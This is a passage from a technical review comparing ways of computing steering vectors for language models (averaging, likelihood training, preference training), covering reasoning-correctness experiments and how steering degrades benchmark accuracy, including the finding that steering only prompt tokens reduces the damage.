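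The other two methods also learn from texts they are given. A preference objective scores both responses with teacher forcing, and the neutral response has no mentions of the bridge to offset the later mentions in the other response. Difference-in-means vectors are often computed by averaging activations over all response tokens, including those that follow the first mention of the bridge. Free generation tests transfer for all three methods, although only the trained vectors can overfit the probabilities of particular tokens.

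Transfer to free generation is guaranteed in one extreme case, when every token of the target response is the most probable one given the true earlier tokens and the model always picks the most probable token. The model then gets the first token right, so it predicts the second from the true text, and so on to the end. This explains how the sentence vectors of Subramani, Suresh and Peters, which trained reliably from different random starts, could reproduce their sentences word for word. A concept vector can't fit dozens of different responses this closely, and it also has to work on prompts that had no target response in training.

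On AxBench, likelihood-trained vectors with factor sampling scored far above vectors computed by averaging on freely generated answers, so teacher-forced training often transfers to free generation well enough to be useful. But no experiment on that benchmark compares each vector's teacher-forced loss with the quality of its free generations, so it's unclear how much the mismatch between training and generation reduces performance.

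### ChainSearch

*On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues, October 2026) tests transfer directly in arithmetic. It introduces ChainSearch, a version of the numbers puzzle from the television show *Countdown*. The player gets six numbers and must combine some of them to reach a target between 100 and 999. With 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and a target of 425, a model might multiply 6 by 75 to get 450, find that this leads nowhere, and go back. It could then multiply 10 by 50 and subtract 75.

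Nwadike and colleagues trained a four-layer model with 3 million parameters to write out this search, including the steps back, and then a final expression, which was correct on 71% of test puzzles. Because the model was small, they could try vectors at many layers, components and points in the search. They compared difference-in-means vectors (successful attempts minus failed ones), probe vectors (the weights of linear classifiers trained to distinguish the two) and likelihood-trained vectors (trained to make correct final expressions more likely).

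By the end of an attempt, the probes could detect success from the activations with an AUROC of about 0.94. The difference-in-means vectors were also fairly consistent. Nwadike and colleagues computed a separate vector at each of several points in the search and measured the average cosine similarity between them. Difference-in-means vectors had the highest median similarity in every type of model component, while likelihood-trained vectors showed no comparable consistency.

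Neither kind of vector reliably improved the answers. In tests that added vectors to attention heads on 256 puzzles, likelihood-trained vectors at best corrected five answers and spoiled three. Difference-in-means vectors corrected five and spoiled four. Probe vectors added to all 22 available heads corrected three and spoiled seven.

These differences are too small to rank the methods. If each changed answer were equally likely to be corrected or spoiled, a split at least as uneven as five to three would occur 73% of the time. At 71% accuracy, the model would get about 74 of the 256 puzzles wrong, so correcting five is a small gain, and the three spoiled answers reduce it to two.

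Nwadike and colleagues tested 236 settings and found no consistent benefit. Steering at more points in the search changed more answers, but mainly for the worse. Using likelihood-trained vectors at their original length, instead of scaling them to length 1, had a similar result. The vectors changed how long the model searched and how often it backtracked, but didn't improve its reasoning overall.

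Nwadike and colleagues may have got somewhat worse results because they compared steering strengths on only 16 validation puzzles per setting. If steering changes about 3% of answers, as in the best result for likelihood-trained vectors, most sets of 16 will contain at most one changed answer, which is too few to identify a good strength.

### What ChainSearch implies for concept steering

The teacher-forcing problem was unusually severe for the likelihood-trained vectors. During training, the model's original search stayed fixed, and the loss covered only the tokens of the final expression. If the search had failed, the target was a correct expression from a reference solution. The vector could therefore lower its loss by making the model write an answer that its search had never found. Training did not reward improving the search, which is how steering would have to help in free generation.

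Steering toward correctness is also much harder than steering toward a concept. The words "Golden Gate Bridge" are the same whatever the question, so raising their probability everywhere is a reasonable start. But the correct expression differs for almost every puzzle, and a fixed vector can't contain all the answers, so it could help only by improving a general process, such as deciding when to backtrack.

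The vector probably also had little left to improve, because the model had already trained on more than 800,000 worked solutions with nearly the same loss. In concept steering, the model would rarely write the target responses on its own, so the gradient is much larger.

For these reasons, the failure on ChainSearch is weak evidence against likelihood-trained concept vectors, and a 3-million-parameter model that knows only arithmetic adds little to that evidence. The experiment is better evidence that a vector can keep the same direction throughout a text without being useful. As on AxBench, a vector that detected a concept well did not necessarily control the model's output well.

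Fixed vectors may still be able to improve reasoning, despite the result of this experiment. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* reports large gains on maths problems from vectors trained by reinforcement learning. This method rewards solutions that the steered model writes itself, which avoids the mismatch between training and use. The paper also used much larger models and kept the vectors active throughout the solution, so the difference in results can't be attributed to the training objective alone.

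### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have measured reliability on individual inputs for all three objectives on the same behaviours. Nwadike and colleagues counted individual successes and failures but didn't test a preference objective. Yang and colleagues ran averaging, likelihood training and RePS on the same concepts but reported average scores. Braun and colleagues expect their predictors to work for BiPO too, but haven't tested this. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* leaves open whether its results apply to trained vectors.

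AxBench's judge already scores every answer separately, so researchers could report how often each method's answers lack the concept, as well as the average score. This wouldn't reveal reversed effects, because unsteered answers already get a concept score of 0 for most AxBench concepts and can't go lower. To find reversed effects, researchers would need to test behaviours that the unsteered model shows some of the time, such as sycophancy, and compare answers to the same prompts with and without each vector.

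## What steering costs in other abilities

A steering vector changes everything the later layers compute, including computations unrelated to the concept. In *AxBench*, Wu and colleagues found that raising the steering factor lowered the instruction score for every steering method they tested. As the factor increased, the concept score rose and then fell in the earlier layers, but mostly kept rising in the later ones.

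A method may control a concept better because it produces more of the concept for the same loss of quality, or only because it steers more strongly and loses more quality. AxBench's three scores alone can't distinguish these cases, because they don't measure whether the steered model still answers correctly.

### Knowledge and arithmetic under steering

Bao and colleagues tested their jointly trained vectors on condensed versions of two benchmarks. MMLU asks multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, and GSM8K sets school maths problems in words. Each prompt included five worked examples. The accuracies below are averages over 50 concepts:

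| Method | MMLU: Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B | GSM8K: Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 54.0% | 74.0% | 74.0% | 79.0% | 93.0% | 97.0% |
| Prompting | 53.7% | 62.1% | 63.8% | 61.0% | 88.6% | 93.4% |
| Likelihood, every token | 41.5% | 54.2% | 41.1% | 10.7% | 8.6% | 6.6% |
| Preference, every token | 37.8% | 41.3% | 39.2% | 5.6% | 4.2% | 6.9% |
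| Likelihood, four prompt tokens | 52.9% | 55.4% | 58.4% | 50.5% | 68.4% | 78.2% |
| Preference, four prompt tokens | 51.3% | 56.2% | 59.2% | 50.3% | 66.8% | 79.2% |

Adding likelihood-trained vectors to every token lowered arithmetic accuracy by 68 to 90 percentage points. Gemma-2-9B, for example, fell from 93.0% to 8.6%. Some of this loss probably comes from having to work an irrelevant concept into a maths answer, since prompting the model to mention the concept also lowered accuracy. But prompting lowered it by only 4 to 18 points on the same problems.

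Bao and colleagues marked an answer wrong when a vector for a programming concept made the model write correct Python code instead of a number. This strict marking can't explain the collapse, because only about a quarter of AxBench's concepts concern code.

Preference-trained vectors reduced accuracy more on five of the six measures. The exception was arithmetic on Qwen, where accuracy fell to about 7% under both objectives and could hardly fall further. The difference between the objectives was clearer when Bao and colleagues cut the steering factors to 80% and 50% of their trained values, with preference-trained vectors giving lower accuracy in all 12 comparisons.

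### Equal factors are not equal strengths

The preference-trained vectors also steered more strongly. On Gemma-2-9B, answers to the arithmetic problems had an average concept score of 1.35 with these vectors and 0.96 with the likelihood-trained ones. A fair test of the objectives would compare the damage from vectors that steer equally strongly.

Bao and colleagues' results allow a rough version of this test. They measured the overall steering score when the user's instruction told the model to avoid the concept, and they did so at the reduced factors too. For Gemma-2-9B, with accuracy averaged over the two benchmarks, the relevant figures are:

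| Vector, added to every token | Score when told to avoid the concept | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood, full factor | 0.791 | 31.4% |
| Likelihood, 80% of the factor | 0.328 | 49.8% |
| Preference, 80% of the factor | 0.512 | 40.6% |

At equal steering strength, the preference-trained vector is an estimated 2 points less accurate than the likelihood-trained one, compared with 9 points at 80% of the factor. The estimate uses a straight line between the two likelihood-trained results, which gives an accuracy of about 42.5% at a score of 0.512. The same calculation gives a gap of about 4 points on Gemma-2-2B and 1 point on Qwen.

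This estimate is crude because it draws a line through only two points and the scores vary widely between concepts, but it suggests that preference training does more damage mainly because it steers more strongly. The trade-off remains after lowering the factor. At half strength, Gemma-2-9B with a likelihood-trained vector recovered to 75.2% on arithmetic, but its score against the opposing instruction fell to 0.124.

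Preference objectives are a particular concern in theory because they can improve a vector's effect on preference, the difference in loss between two responses, while worsening its effect on utility. *Why Steering Works* (2026) separates these two effects. In the earlier pelican pair, the unsteered log-likelihoods were −120 for the target and −20 for the neutral response. A vector that changed these to −125 and −60 would get a BiPO score of 0.1 × (−5 + 40) = 3.5 and a loss of only 0.03. But both responses would be less likely, so the model would probably write something else.

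This vector would increase the loss under the language-modelling objective. It would also increase the preference loss that Bao and colleagues used, because that loss's scaling term gives the target far more weight than the neutral response. The problem is therefore more plausible for BiPO than for the vectors in the table.

### Steering only four prompt tokens

Where a steering vector is added affects other abilities much more than which objective trained it. When Bao and colleagues added vectors to only the first two and last two tokens of the prompt, the drop in arithmetic performance shrank to between 18 and 29 points. The two objectives then differed by less than 2 points on every measure.

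This works through attention. As the model reads a prompt, each attention head computes two vectors for every token. The key determines how much later tokens attend to that token, and the value is the information they take from it. The model stores both and consults them whenever it writes a new token. Prompt-only steering proceeds as follows:

1. At the chosen layer, the model adds $\alpha v$ to the residual streams of the four selected tokens.
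2. The layers above compute altered keys and values for those tokens and store them.
3. While writing its answer, the model reads the altered keys and values through attention, but nothing more goes onto the new tokens' own residual streams.

A vector applied to every token, rather than only to the prompt, disturbs each step of a long calculation. Bao and colleagues compared attention in Gemma-2-2B under the two kinds of vector, using one concept and one question about baking a cake. In the first layer after the intervention, the every-token vector made three of the eight attention heads almost stop attending to the words of the question and attend mostly to the marker at the start of the text. The prompt-only vector left the pattern close to normal. One question and one concept are weak evidence for a general mechanism, but the result is consistent with a model losing track of a maths problem.

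The result depends on which tokens are steered. In a test on ten concepts per model, steering the whole prompt gave Gemma-2-9B a higher concept score than steering four tokens (1.41 against 1.14) but a lower overall score (0.71 against 0.92). Bao and colleagues suggest that the first few tokens carry only formatting, so changing them does little harm but also adds little of the concept, while the last few strongly affect what comes next. Steering both the first and last few tokens worked better than steering either group alone.

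A researcher also can't just apply an existing every-token vector to four tokens, because prompt-only and every-token vectors for the same concept had cosine similarities below 0.25. With suitable training, the weaker prompt-only intervention didn't reduce control on AxBench. For both objectives and all three models, prompt-only vectors had higher overall steering scores than jointly trained every-token vectors. With preference training on Gemma-2-9B, for example, prompt-only vectors scored 0.905 and every-token vectors scored 0.886.

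*Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026), which studies a different kind of steering, gives some independent support. It reports that the best baseline settings collapsed on MMLU when the intervention covered every token, and the model wrote fragments of web addresses. Steering only the last prompt token avoided this.

### The weakness with long prompts

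AxBench prompts average about 17 tokens, so four tokens are nearly a quarter of the prompt. The arithmetic prompts include worked examples and are about 1,000 tokens long. On the arithmetic prompts, likelihood-trained prompt-only vectors had concept scores of 0.33 on Gemma-2-2B and 0.51 on Gemma-2-9B, compared with 1.18 and 0.96 for every-token vectors. The prompt-only vectors also had lower overall steering scores.

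Some of the accuracy they preserved on the Gemma models may therefore reflect weak steering. Qwen gives a cleaner comparison because both kinds of likelihood-trained vector had a concept score of about 1.02. At that strength, arithmetic accuracy was 78.2% with the prompt-only vector and 6.6% with the every-token one. This is the best evidence that the damage comes largely from steering every token and isn't an unavoidable result of expressing the concept.

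### Why BiPO's vectors looked harmless

Cao and colleagues reported almost no loss of other abilities from BiPO, although they added their vectors to every token. They tested four persona vectors on Llama 2 7B Chat with 30 MMLU questions from each of 57 subjects. Accuracy was 45.9% without steering and between 45.4% and 46.0% with steering factors of 1 and −1.

This is compatible with the collapse that Bao and colleagues found, because the experiments differ in at least three ways:

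- **The concepts.** A power-seeking persona has little to express in a chemistry question. AxBench vectors learn to force a topic into answers where it doesn't belong.
- **The strength.** A factor of 1 changed the personas only moderately, and Cao and colleagues didn't report MMLU accuracy at larger factors.
- **The test.** A multiple-choice question needs one correct choice, while a maths problem needs a whole chain of correct steps. If steering gave each token a 1% chance of a fatal slip, a one-token answer would survive 99% of the time and a 150-token solution only 22% of the time.

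The last difference appears in Bao and colleagues' results, where the same likelihood-trained vectors lowered MMLU scores by 13 to 33 points and arithmetic scores by 68 to 90. Llama 2 also started only about 21 points above the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so its accuracy had less room to fall than that of the newer models.

Other tests of steering broad behaviours at modest strengths gave results similar to BiPO's. Braun reports that Panickssery and colleagues found that contrastive activation addition lowered MMLU scores by only a couple of points at factors of 1 and −1, while large factors made free-form text worse. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports changes typically below 5% on MMLU and on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall. A small loss on MMLU is therefore not an advantage specific to preference training.

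### Whether averaging is gentler

Averaged vectors can also severely damage other abilities when they steer strongly. On Llama 3.1 8B, *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) found that mean-difference methods steered well but lost 50% to 75% of the model's performance on other tasks. It proposes restricting the vector to directions perpendicular to attention keys. An attention score depends on the dot product of a query and a key, so shifting the query perpendicular to the key leaves the score unchanged. The restricted method kept over 95% of the steering effect of the corresponding unrestricted method and reduced the loss to under 10%, which again suggests that disrupted attention is a major source of damage.

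Yang and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of objectives, from their experiments on matched pairs. These are the changes in AxBench's three scores relative to the unsteered model, on 50 text concepts with one factor per method:

| Method | 2B: concept gain | Instruction loss | Fluency loss | 9B: concept gain | Instruction loss | Fluency loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
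| Likelihood | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| RePS | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.17 | 1.39 | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Averaging lost fewer points on instructions than RePS, but it raised the concept score much less. For each point of concept score gained, averaging lost 1.67 points of instruction and fluency combined on the 2B model and 1.13 on the 9B model, while RePS lost 0.71 and 0.58. If damage grows faster than the concept score as the steering factor rises, this comparison favours averaging because it steers more weakly, yet averaging still did worse.

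This fits the earlier toy example, where most of the difference-in-means vector's length came from a coordinate unrelated to the concept. The likelihood figures are less informative, especially on the 9B model, because of the weak training settings mentioned earlier.

The losses grew when the prompts were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish. On the 2B model, the loss in instruction following rose from 0.27 to 0.61 for averaging and from 0.48 to 0.82 for RePS, while their concept gains barely changed. So a steering factor that looks acceptable in English may be too strong in another language.

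Yang and colleagues also combined 11 measures of side effects, including MMLU, maths, reading tasks, social bias and responses to harmful requests. Methods that compute vectors without optimisation, such as averaging, generally had worse trade-offs than trained ones. No activation steering method expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without also causing more side effects. This held in over 99% of cases when they weighted the measures at random instead of equally. Averaged vectors can also weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, removed much of this side effect while largely keeping the intended effect.

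Adding some weak vectors slightly improved the 2B model's MMLU accuracy, but the gain disappeared or became a loss when Yang and colleagues subtracted the same vectors. The effect of steering on other abilities therefore depends on the vector's direction as well as its length, so a training objective might be able to reduce the damage.

### The comparison nobody has run

None of these experiments compares the three objectives on equal terms. Bao and colleagues trained vectors well with both of their objectives but ran no capability tests on averaged vectors. Yang and colleagues included all three objectives, but their likelihood vector was poorly tuned and the strength of control differed between methods. Cao and colleagues measured MMLU accuracy only for BiPO.

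A fair test would use the same matched pairs for all three vectors and scale each vector to give the same concept score on ordinary prompts. It would then measure accuracy on problems that need long worked answers, since multiple-choice tests can miss most of the damage. Running the test with both every-token and prompt-only steering would also show whether the objective still matters when the vector is applied to only a few tokens. The prompt-only version would need a way to build averaged vectors suited to prompt-only steering, which Bao and colleagues leave to future work.
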